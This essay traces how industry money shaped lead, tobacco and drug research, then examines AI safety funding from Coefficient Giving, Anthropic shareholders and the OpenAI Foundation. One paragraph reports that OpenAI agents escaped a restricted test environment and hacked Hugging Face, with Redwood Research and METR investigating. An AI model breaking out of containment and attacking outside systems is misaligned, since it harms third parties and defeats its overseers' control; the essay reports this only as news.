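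The idea of a natural balance may have come from the funder. In a 1960 interview Frank Howard, a former Standard Oil executive, recalled that Midgley had argued "from the outset" that everyone took in lead and got rid of it, which the companies thought settled the problem. If Howard remembered correctly, Kehoe spent his career testing a theory that his sponsors had believed before they hired him.

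### Patterson and the natural level

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth when he found that lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept getting into his samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals to keep it out. He then realised that other researchers had mistaken contamination for natural lead.

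In 1965 Patterson published his conclusions in a medical journal. According to Caltech, he estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors and were suffering "severe chronic lead insult". He also estimated that city air contained about 2,000 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had used "normal" to mean both common and harmless, but Patterson insisted on "typical" because a common level can still be poisonous. His early figures relied partly on geochemical reasoning, but later measurements of polar ice and ocean sediments confirmed that most of the lead in recent layers came from human activity.

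That made step one wrong by a factor of about a hundred. It did not prove that typical levels caused illness, but Patterson argued that they probably did, because the body's response to a poison increases gradually with the dose rather than starting suddenly at a threshold.

Kehoe, one of the journal's reviewers, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the field but recommended publishing the paper to expose its faults. He added that nobody could hide the issue. He is unlikely to have given that advice if he knew that Patterson was right.

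By Patterson's account, visitors from Ethyl tried to "buy me out through research support" that would produce results they liked. He responded with a lecture predicting that science would shut down their business. His long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and a substantial one with the American Petroleum Institute then lapsed, and some Caltech trustees pressed for his dismissal. Much of this comes from a letter Patterson wrote in 1992, and the order of events does not prove that Ethyl caused the losses. He kept his job and found other funding.

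In June 1966 both men testified before Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee on pollution. Muskie asked Kehoe whether he was certain that lead did no harm below the level of recognised poisoning. Kehoe replied that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive". This was probably true, but he had gained that experience through work the companies paid for.

Kehoe's influence outlasted the hearing. In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned a report on airborne lead from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy's panel had no members who had worked on the subject. It left out Patterson and three other experienced researchers who thought lead dangerous, and it took on Kehoe and employees of DuPont and Ethyl as consultants. A DuPont scientist drafted the section on lead's effects on adults. In its 1972 report, the panel found no conclusive evidence that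 lead in the air was raising levels in people's blood. The industry publicized the report widely.

The law changed first. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, and Ethyl sued. A federal appeals court ruled in 1976 that the Clean Air Act was meant to be precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm. The ruling ended the legal force of Kehoe's rule after half a century. Leaded petrol disappeared partly for health reasons and partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to clean up exhaust.

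### Children below the threshold

In 1943 Randolph Byers and Elizabeth Lord reported lasting behavioural and learning problems in children who had survived lead poisoning. According to Kovarik, people from the lead industry offered Byers research money to keep him quiet and threatened to sue when he refused, and his research on the subject stopped. Kehoe, however, wrote to the trade association in 1944 that he was inclined to agree with Byers and had seen serious mental impairment in children who had recovered from lead poisoning.

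Byers had studied visibly ill children, but Needleman, a psychiatrist and paediatrician, wanted to know how lead affected children who seemed well. He and his colleagues collected about 2,500 baby teeth from schoolchildren because teeth accumulate lead over years, while blood mainly shows recent exposure. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as family income. A study of this kind cannot rule out every other cause, but researchers in several countries found the same pattern. According to PBS's *The Man Who Warned the World About Lead*, earlier researchers had thought lead poisoning was a brief illness that doctors could easily treat.

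In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data. The EPA's science advisers eventually dismissed the charge. A federal misconduct inquiry followed in 1991, prompted by a suggestion from a law firm representing Ethyl. Needleman was cleared again, but he asked what such an ordeal would do to younger scientists considering studying a commercial product.

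The official standards for children fell as the evidence improved:

| Date | Micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood | What the figure was |
|---|---|---|
| Until the 1960s | 60 to 80 | Kehoe's thresholds for visible poisoning |
| 1972 | 40 | Surgeon General's standard for children |
| 1985 | 25 | Revised standard |
| Early 1990s | 10 | Revised standard |
| Since 2021 | 3.5 | Reference value of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |

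Kehoe's figure of 80 is about 23 times today's reference value, but he was trying to identify the level at which harm began. The current value is set to pick out the 2.5% of young children with the most lead in their blood, so that doctors can remove the source. The agency does not regard lower levels as safe. In the mid-1970s, the average American child under six had 16.5 micrograms, a level that Kehoe's standard treated as harmless but that would lead doctors today to look for the source.

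The Nation (2000) estimated that petrol exposed about 68 million young American children to toxic amounts of lead between 1927 and 1987. Nobody knows how many of them independent research would have protected.

### What a near-monopoly does to a young field

Kehoe seems to have believed his conclusions, and he also gave the lead industry unwelcome warnings. At a medical conference in 1933 he called for "strenuous efforts" to remove lead from children's surroundings, and in 1953 he urged the trade association to give up lead in interior paint. He was right about these dangers but wrong about the petrol additive sold by his main sponsor, Ethyl. Because Ethyl did not sell paint, his warnings did it little harm.

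Some of the industry's other experts were less candid. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who studied the additive for Ethyl, wrote in 1925 that he was "convinced that there is some hazard" but asked that his remarks stay confidential. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and a consultant to Ethyl, defended leaded petrol in an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health*.

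Tobacco companies put much of their effort into casting doubt on damaging research that others had funded. Lead companies faced much less of this research because they funded most of the field themselves. Both industries found uncertainty useful. As late as 1975, a defender of leaded petrol argued that ignorance of its effects was "a reason for continued research but not a reason for stringent restrictions". That argument is far more effective when the people asking for more research also control who does it.

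Kehoe's sincerity did little to prevent his mistakes, which were of a kind that honest people make. Another laboratory with cleaner equipment or a better comparison group could have found them in a few years. No such laboratory existed, so the field accepted his mistakes as basic facts, and they shaped what doctors would diagnose as poisoning. Officials who wanted an expert turned to Kehoe or to someone who had learned from him. The person who finally found the error had developed his methods to date the Earth, a question in which lead companies had no stake.

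In industry's defense, the government had declined to pay for research, and without industry's money there might have been hardly any. Kehoe's work did make factories safer. But his results also allowed officials to treat the question of danger to the public as settled, when with no research it would at least have remained open.

AI safety research is also a young field, and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving supplies a large share of its charitable funding. A dominant funder can preserve a mistaken belief that something is safe, or that it is dangerous. Kehoe's sponsors believed lead was harmless, and he never properly tested that belief. Funders who believe AI is extremely dangerous could likewise end up with a field where nobody has the money, or much reason, to check whether they overestimate the danger.

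## Where AI safety money comes from and what the donors own

Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety research, had no AI product to protect when it entered the field, whereas General Motors was already selling the additive it hired Robert Kehoe to study. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, was funding safety research before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, according to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Coefficient. Over the following decade, though, Coefficient's donors and leaders acquired close ties to Anthropic. Most of the new money that AI safety groups now hope for is in Anthropic and OpenAI shares.

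### A fortune from Facebook

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 to give away their fortune. Coefficient chooses where most of that money goes. It has directed more than $8 billion in giving since 2014, according to the Associated Press, but that includes global health, animal welfare and the effective altruism movement as well as AI safety. Facebook's parent company, Meta, now builds AI models, so any Meta shares the couple still own are AI wealth in a loose sense, although Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

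AI safety used to be a small part of the total. In 2024 Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety research, security, and recruiting and training researchers, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. For 2026 its staff expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI work, as they wrote in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That would be about six times the 2024 figure, though it may include kinds of work that the 2024 figure left out.

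The $1 billion is also hard to reconcile with Coefficient's other figures. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected it to give away $2 billion in 2026. Roughly half of that is for global health charities recommended by GiveWell, as TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports. If AI took the other half, nothing would be left for farm animals or Coefficient's other causes. The figures are probably rounded, but they suggest that AI now takes somewhat less than half of what Coefficient spends.

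This money's share of all AI safety funding is harder to determine. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, warns that many of its figures are best guesses and that some money appears twice, because Coefficient funds organisations that other funders also list or support. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving conceded that it holds "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", called the field badly underfunded and, as Transformer notes, asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Kehoe's sponsors never published such an appeal, but an appeal reduces a funder's influence only if other donors contribute and make their own choices.

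Coefficient has also become more active in deciding what research gets done. Its staff wrote in the recruitment post that they had closed an open call for proposals to spend more time finding people to fill gaps they had identified. The Council for Tobacco Research, by contrast, mostly waited for scientists' proposals. A funder that knows what it wants can get important questions answered faster, but if it is wrong about which questions are important, its mistake affects more of the field.

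In November 2025 Coefficient gave about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be working against their users. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR, the evaluator mentioned earlier, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to TNW. In this case at least, a fortune made outside OpenAI paid for the outside investigators. Berger told Smith that this capacity to investigate "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", since government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff.

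### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Coefficient's early money went to an AI developer as well as to independent researchers. In March 2017 Coefficient recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so the grant bought no shares, but it did bring influence. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the organisation's safety and governance work with one other board member. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

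The money therefore flowed in the opposite direction from tobacco and lead money. A charity worried about a technology paid the organisation developing it, hoping to make its work safer. Critics of industry funding usually have other arrangements in mind, but this one has its own problem, because a funder that has spent $30 million on a partnership, and sent its own director to help run things, has a motive to believe the partnership is working.

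When Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, recommended a very large grant to OpenAI, he had unusually close personal ties to its staff. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. He was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page announcing the grant before Open Philanthropy published it.

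Readers know about these ties because Open Philanthropy voluntarily disclosed them, a practice it largely ended five months later. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that since August 2017 it has generally not published relationships between its staff and its grantees, and that it removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It gave privacy as one reason, a fair concern in a small field where colleagues live together and marry. It left up a few disclosures that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand a grant. Still, the change removed the information a reader would use to decide how far to discount a grantee's findings, shortly before the field's social ties began to involve large amounts of money.

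### Karnofsky and Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei became vice-presidents at OpenAI after the grant and left to found Anthropic with five colleagues in 2021. Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, married Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic.

The marriage gave Karnofsky a much larger conflict of interest than the one he had disclosed in 2017. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders together held about 1.69 billion shares shortly before the company went public. At the offering price of $83, an average founder's stake was worth about $20 billion. After 2021, while he was still at Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky was a leader of the largest AI safety funder and was married to a co-founder of a company whose models the funder's grantees might study. This does not show that he changed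 a grant to help Anthropic. He no longer has a say over the grants, and Berger has been the funder's chief executive since 2023.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, led work on the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy announced in February 2026, which sets out how the company will deal with dangerous abilities in its models. The policy recommends that leading companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer reports that Karnofsky himself wrote that many Anthropic employees are friends with people in AI safety and could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer with no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from people who own them.

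These ties go back a long way, which makes them harder to interpret. In 2010, long before anyone in the group had AI shares, Dario Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog about one of his donations. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) describes how a former White House official recently used the post to attack him. Amodei and Karnofsky evidently shared an interest in effective giving before Anthropic gave them a financial reason to know each other, which weakens the suggestion that its money created the friendship. But it also means that the leaders of a major AI company and of its field's main charitable funder came from one small circle of friends, who already agreed and would not need payment to keep agreeing.

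### Moskovitz's Anthropic shares

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. For some years, then, the person paying for most of Coefficient's grants stood to gain financially if Anthropic did well.

According to the Associated Press, a spokesperson for the couple told the New York Times that they moved the stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not personally profit from it. The transfer answers the simplest accusation, that Moskovitz funds AI safety research to enrich himself. It goes further than a promise to give the shares away later, since he has already given them up.

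But the couple have not said which nonprofit it is, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept the shares, how much they are worth, or whether the proceeds will pay for AI safety research. If the proceeds do fund that research, Anthropic's success still increases the budget. Moskovitz has moved from the position of an investor to that of a foundation that holds AI shares. Such a foundation has no private reason to want a high share price, but a high price lets it do more of what it considers good.

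### Berger's reply

Smith told Berger that some people see Coefficient as the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger answered, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and said he did not think Coefficient had the same personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI as the others involved. He also pointed out that Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, fund many of the same causes and share information.

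Berger is right about the past. Moskovitz and Tuna's money came overwhelmingly from Facebook, and Coefficient took up AI safety before Anthropic existed, so neither it nor its donors could have been protecting the company. Berger recalls that people found the subject "really weird" ten years ago, and that Coefficient thought the danger improbable but large enough to deserve attention. He had his own doubts about the subject when he arrived to work on global health.

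His reply is weaker as a forecast. Smith calls Coefficient "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expects it to become one of the two main channels for the new AI money, along with the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient has set up separate funds for its causes, open to outside donors, and uses its website to seek people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. So far it has raised over $300 million for global health and wellbeing from donors other than Good Ventures. A newly rich Anthropic employee with little free time is an obvious candidate to give to the AI safety fund.

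Berger plays down how much of the new money Coefficient will steer. In July 2026 he debated the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, and the magazine Asterisk, another Coefficient grantee, published the debate as *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Berger said he expected new donors to defer to organisations like his "well under 50 percent" of the time. He noted that about half of the money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which will not defer at all. Coefficient could still take in a great deal of Anthropic wealth. If most of its AI safety budget one day comes from Anthropic's employees, the nickname will be much harder to reject.

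### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety groups have already had one rush of money from a young industry. In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund to protect humanity's long-term future, with AI among its main concerns. The fund hoped to give away at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, in its first year. Applicants who had relied on small grants now had a very large donor to approach besides Open Philanthropy.

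In the same year, FTX and its sister trading firm put about $500 million into Anthropic. Bankman-Fried's businesses owned a large piece of an AI company while his charity paid for research on the dangers of AI. The fund's money came from cryptocurrency, though, and the fund did not last long enough to show whether the stake would have affected its grants.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, after it emerged that the firm had been using its customers' deposits. The Future Fund's staff resigned. Nonprofits that had counted on its promised grants did not get them, and some that had received money had to pay it back because it might have belonged to FTX's customers. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of effective altruism's best-known organisations, agreed to return about $27 million. Bankman-Fried received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. In 2024 the administrators of the bankrupt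 firm sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion. The profit went towards repaying FTX's creditors, and AI safety groups got none of it.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a nonprofit that studies the welfare of wild animals, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned from the episode not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Charities are less likely to have to return Anthropic's money. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argued to Transformer that even if the AI industry crashed, nobody would demand the return of gifts that employees had made from honestly earned shares. But a charity that had hired staff in the expectation of future gifts would be in as much trouble after such a crash as after a fraud.

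### Jaan Tallinn

The Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, has both invested in AI and funded AI safety for longer than almost anyone. He was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and he led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, in which Moskovitz also bought shares. He gives tens of millions of dollars a year, much of it for AI safety, largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A panel of recommenders assesses applications to the fund, and Tallinn and any other donors make the final decisions.

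Tallinn appears to have a worse conflict of interest than Moskovitz, because he personally chose to invest in two of the leading AI companies. But he also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its March 2023 open letter, which asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A pause would have held back a company in which he had invested, though one example does not show that large shareholders are usually willing to accept a loss.

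### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Newspapers soon published very large estimates of how much money would go to charity as a result. These estimates combine money at different stages, from shares Anthropic has already set aside to promises the founders are free to break.

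| Source of money | Value | How firm it is | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Voluntary and revocable | The founders have not decided |
| Shares pledged by employees | About $20 billion at $83 | Mostly locked up until spring 2027 | Charities of many kinds |
| Anthropic's match of those shares | About $46 billion at $83 | The company has published its matching rules | Charities of many kinds |
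| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion at $83 | In a company subsidiary, with no timetable for giving | Possibly nonprofits or direct payments to groups of people |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | About $130 billion in October 2025 | The foundation owns it; $25 billion pledged without a deadline | Health, jobs, mental health and preparing society for AI |

The founders' pledge is the least certain. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), Anthropic's filing for the share sale calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. They cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year. At least one plans to give to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children that is unrelated to AI safety.

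The pledge's value also depends heavily on when one measures it. Transformer put it at $37.8 billion in March 2026, using the valuation from a private funding round the month before. In October, Sataua estimated about $79 billion from a later private price. By November, it was worth $112 billion at the offering price. The founders had not promised anything more over that period. The estimates use slightly different counts of their shares, but nearly all of the increase came from the higher share price.

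The employees' gifts are more definite. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge, three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. The match cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which quotes the company's filing. In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, so some of them had cash to give before the company went public.

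Many employees will give through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts. The donor gives money or shares irrevocably, takes the tax benefit at once, and later advises where the money should go. The law sets no deadline for passing it on to working charities. In the Asterisk debate, Reich called these funds "a scandal" because the firms that run them earn fees for as long as the money stays in the accounts. Berger replied that they pay out around 20% of their assets a year on average, far more than the 5% required of private foundations. Reich accepted that rough average but pointed out that nobody publishes figures for individual accounts, so a few donors who give quickly could raise the average while many give nothing. Shares in such an account no longer belong to the employee but may not reach an AI safety group or any other working charity for years.

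Anthropic's own fund is a smaller donor to AI safety than its size suggests. Anthropic has placed 846.8 million of its shares, 5% of the total, in the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company it wholly owns. Until Anthropic sets up some other arrangement, its own board decides how to spend the money. The board may add up to another 2% each time the share price rises by half and stays there for most of about six months of trading. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests using the fund for large gifts to nonprofits or for direct payments to specific groups, perhaps including workers who lose out because of AI. The company says its AI safety research will stay in-house because that work also has commercial value.

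Readers can learn very little about AI safety funding from a headline such as "$156 billion for charity", because such totals don't separate AI safety from malaria nets, animal welfare or other causes. The $156 billion figure is a TechCrunch estimate that leaves out the founders' pledge and is based on a share price of about $95. Four days later the price was $87.64, and Canelakes calculated that the same promises were worth $144 billion.

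The gifts Anthropic has announced so far are small compared with the promises, and few of them are for AI safety research. It pledged $50 million for nonprofits around San Francisco, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and similar causes. It has committed $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to a program that places young workers in nonprofits to help them use AI. The $40 million it gave in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, is political spending, not research funding.

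### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and that nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business that grew out of it. The foundation owns 26% of the company and appoints its board, according to Olson. Its stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI agreed with regulators on its new structure in October 2025.

For most of the intervening years, the nonprofit gave away very little. Its reported expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI created its commercial arm. According to its tax filings, it made $7.6 million in grants in 2024 (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*). In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to various causes with no timetable, and in March 2026 it promised to grant at least $1 billion over the following year. That is more than 130 times what it gave in 2024, so its record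 is little evidence of whether it can do this well.

Much of that money will go to medical research and to softening AI's effects on jobs and mental health. The part closest to AI safety is a programme on "AI resilience", meaning preparation for problems that more capable AI will cause, headed by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. A researcher seeking a grant to show that OpenAI's models are dangerous would be applying to one of the company's founders, at the foundation that controls it. This is a more direct conflict of interest than anything at Coefficient. The Council for Tobacco Research had a similar conflict, because representatives of cigarette companies served as directors. Unlike the Council, OpenAI's foundation has legal control of the company, so it could order the company to act on the findings if it took its mission seriously.

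### What happens if AI shares fall

Nan Ransohoff, who runs public goods work at the payments company Stripe, produced the most widely quoted estimate of the new money in May 2026. She put the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. If the donors give away 10% a year, charities will receive $37 billion a year, or $18.5 billion if the shares lose half their value.

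The rate at which donors give matters just as much, as these calculations show:

| Case | Assets | Share given each year | Yearly giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransohoff's estimate | $370 billion | 10% | $37 billion |
| Share prices halve | $185 billion | 10% | $18.5 billion |
| Donors give only what private foundations must | $370 billion | 5% | $18.5 billion |
| Donors give like earlier generations of the wealthy | $370 billion | 1.5% | About $5.6 billion |

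The last row uses the top of Reich's range for rich donors in earlier booms. He thought Ransohoff's figure could also be far too low, because people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have a strong reason to spend their money now. Ransohoff noted that yearly giving could approach $100 billion if share prices doubled and donors gave faster. Berger accepted 10% as reasonable but warned that everything depends on the value of "two specific and potentially volatile companies".

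These sums are for philanthropy as a whole, but AI safety is such a small field that even a tiny fraction of them would greatly increase its funding. Less than 3% of $37 billion would match the $1 billion that Coefficient's staff expected to direct to AI work in 2026. The field would then have the equivalent of roughly two funders of Coefficient's size, and half of its budget would depend on the value of AI shares.

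TNW concludes from this that if AI shares fall, the money for checking AI systems will shrink just as the need for checking grows. That would be true if investors sold because a model had caused a disaster, but if they sold because AI had turned out to be less capable than they hoped, there might be less danger to study. It may be more worrying when AI advances quickly and the shares soar, because safety groups then have plenty of money, but more of it comes from people whose wealth depends on the advance continuing.

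Falling prices would not cut budgets immediately, because a foundation can draw on its reserves and a donor can give a larger share of what remains. Moskovitz and Tuna's money also offers some protection because it came from a different business, although technology shares often fall together. Smaller groups that rely on a few Anthropic employees would have much less protection.

### What a pledge does to a donor's interests

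A founder who promises to give away 80% of her shares has a smaller private stake in the company than she seems to. Suppose she owns $20 billion worth, about the average for Anthropic's founders at the offering price, and the price halves. Her shares would lose $10 billion in value, but only $2 billion of that would be money she had planned to keep. The charities she had planned to support would lose the other $8 billion. Losing $2 billion is still a strong incentive, but it is a fifth of what she would lose without the pledge.

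The charities' $8 billion gives her another reason to want a high price. If she believes that AI could kill everyone and that her donations reduce the risk, she may care about that money more than about her own. Research that led governments to restrict Anthropic would cost her cause billions of dollars. She might still fund it if she thought the restrictions would do more good than the money. But she could also sincerely persuade herself that the safest course for the world is for Anthropic to prosper and for her to give the proceeds away, because people are usually less suspicious of a wish to have more to give than of their own greed.

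An Anthropic founder could donate nearly all his shares and still help run the company that his grantees study. Under the structure that Anthropic planned before its listing, the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share. Sataua explains that a founder can give away 98% of the ordinary shares he held at the listing and still help decide how to vote that special share. A separate trust can appoint most of the board, which limits the founders' control.

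Donors could break the link between AI share prices and safety budgets by selling the shares and investing the proceeds outside AI. A donor-advised fund or foundation can do this as soon as it is free to sell. Most Anthropic employees will not be free to sell until the spring of 2027, and some of the founders' shares may stay locked up until November of that year.

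## Statistical studies of sponsorship and results

Share registers and grant records show who would gain from a finding, but not whether money changes what researchers find. To test whether it does, researchers gather many studies of one question, sort them by funder and compare the conclusions. Nobody has published such a comparison for AI safety research. The nearest evidence comes from comparisons of research on tobacco, medicine, chemicals and mobile phones, and from counts of financial ties in technology research.

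### Reviews of passive smoking

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California published the best-known comparison in the medical journal JAMA in 1998. They searched two medical databases and a collection of conference proceedings for review articles on passive smoking, and found 106 published between 1980 and 1995. Review articles summarise existing research, so their authors were mostly judging the same evidence, although the later ones had more of it.

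BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* describes 106 reviews about passive smoking. Of the 31 written by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

Barnes and Bero then checked whether something other than industry ties could explain the gap. They used logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with a result while holding the others constant. It gives an odds ratio, the odds of a conclusion in one group divided by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. The odds ratio for industry ties was 88.4. For peer review, the disease studied and the year of publication, the ratios were between 1.1 and 1.6, and chance could easily have produced them.

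In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a later account of this work, Bero concludes that sponsorship appeared to influence the reviews regardless of their quality. The odds ratio for quality is too imprecise to show this. It was 1.5, with a confidence interval from below 0.1 to 67.5, so the study could have missed a large effect in either direction. The interval for industry ties was also wide, from 16 to 477, because only two reviews with such ties found harm, but even an odds ratio of 16 is a very large effect.

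Tied authors were about seven times as likely as others to find no harm (94% against 13%). The BMJ reported that they were 88 times more likely, but 88 is an odds ratio, and odds grow much faster than percentages when nearly everyone in a group agrees. The odds of "no harm" were 29 to 2, or 14.5, among tied reviews and 10 to 65, or about 0.15, among the others. Dividing one by the other gives 94, which the adjustment for other factors reduced to 88. Bero makes a similar slip in writing that reviews finding no harm were about 90 times more likely to have industry funding. They were about 25 times more likely, since tied authors wrote 29 of the 39 reviews that found no harm and 2 of the 67 that found harm.

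### How much a "no harm" verdict was worth

With these counts, a reader can work out how far to discount a tied author. Passive smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases, so the share of each group that found no harm is that group's error rate. Nobody can observe what the same people would have written if the smoke had been harmless, so the calculation has to assume that every reviewer, tied or not, would have found no harm.

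This calculation assumes that every review would conclude "no harm" if smoke were harmless. If smoke is harmful, the chance of that conclusion is 10 in 75 for an author without tobacco industry ties and 29 in 31 for an author with them. A "no harm" conclusion therefore multiplies the odds that smoke is harmless by 7.5 (1 divided by 10/75) when the author has no ties, and by about 1.07 (1 divided by 29/31) when the author has them. A reader who began with no opinion, at 50%, would be 88% confident that smoke was harmless after reading an untied review that said so, and 52% confident after reading a tied one.

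The assumption that untied authors never report harm by mistake is generous, since some of them may have disliked smoking enough to report harm where there was none. If a fifth of them would have reported harm from harmless smoke, their finding of "no harm" would multiply the odds of harmlessness by 6 instead of 7.5. Their finding of "harmful" would weaken much more. It settles the question under the original assumption, but would multiply the odds of harm by only about 4.3 under this one.

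A reader also can't multiply by 7.5 again for each further review, because the reviewers had read many of the same studies and a second review largely repeats the first. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for them, so few readers at the time could have applied any discount.

### What the company files add

The counts do not show whether the tobacco industry changed its authors' minds or found people who already doubted the harm, but company files show that at least one author changed a conclusion. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes how Philip Morris commissioned consultants to write reviews for medical journals. One consultant originally concluded that second-hand smoke was an independent risk factor for sudden infant death, but company executives persuaded him to write that its role was "less well established".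 He disclosed the funding but not how much the company had shaped the article.

Bero also describes a study of misreported smoking among Japanese couples. A law firm for the tobacco industry managed the project, and an industry consultant published the results as sole author. One of the original Japanese investigators had kept the data and later showed that the paper left some of it out, and that including it changed the conclusion.

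Comparing conclusions can also miss a bias in which questions get studied, because a study of air pollution that never mentions cigarettes has no conclusion about smoking to count. Between 1989 and 1993, the tobacco industry's Center for Indoor Air Research gave about $11.2 million to projects reviewed by outside scientists and about $4 million to projects reviewed by tobacco executives. Of the projects the scientists reviewed, 70% examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Most of the projects the executives reviewed measured how much smoke people breathed in rather than how it affected their health, though almost two-thirds of them concerned second-hand smoke.

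### Drugs and medical devices

Medicine has by far the most evidence. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The review collected 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. These figures are risk ratios, so if 60% of independent trials found that a drug worked, about 76% of sponsored trials would. The review could not determine whether sponsored studies reported fewer harms, because only four papers had usable figures and these were too imprecise.

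Cochrane found that sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard quality checks, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments properly, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug. The bias therefore does not come from obviously bad trials. Some of it lies in how researchers wrote up their findings, because the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often. The rest could come from choices that the checks do not cover, such as testing a new drug against too small a dose of an old one.

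Part of the gap also has an innocent explanation. Trials are expensive, and a company prefers to pay for them when it already has good reason to think the product works. Cochrane nevertheless states that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, although a comparison of published studies cannot establish that sponsorship is the cause.

### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A, which manufacturers use to make hard plastics and the lining of food cans, leaches into food and acts somewhat like the hormone oestrogen. The biologists Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes reviewed the animal research on low doses in *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A* (2005). Of the 115 studies published by the end of 2004, 94 reported significant effects. In 31 publications, effects appeared below the dose that regulators considered safe. More than 90% of government-funded studies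 found effects, but no industry-funded study did.

Vom Saal and Hughes also offered an explanation for the studies that found no harm from bisphenol A. Many had used a strain of rat that responds poorly to oestrogen. Some industry-funded studies had ignored their positive controls, animals given a substance already known to have an effect. If those animals show no change, the experiment could not have detected harm from bisphenol A either.

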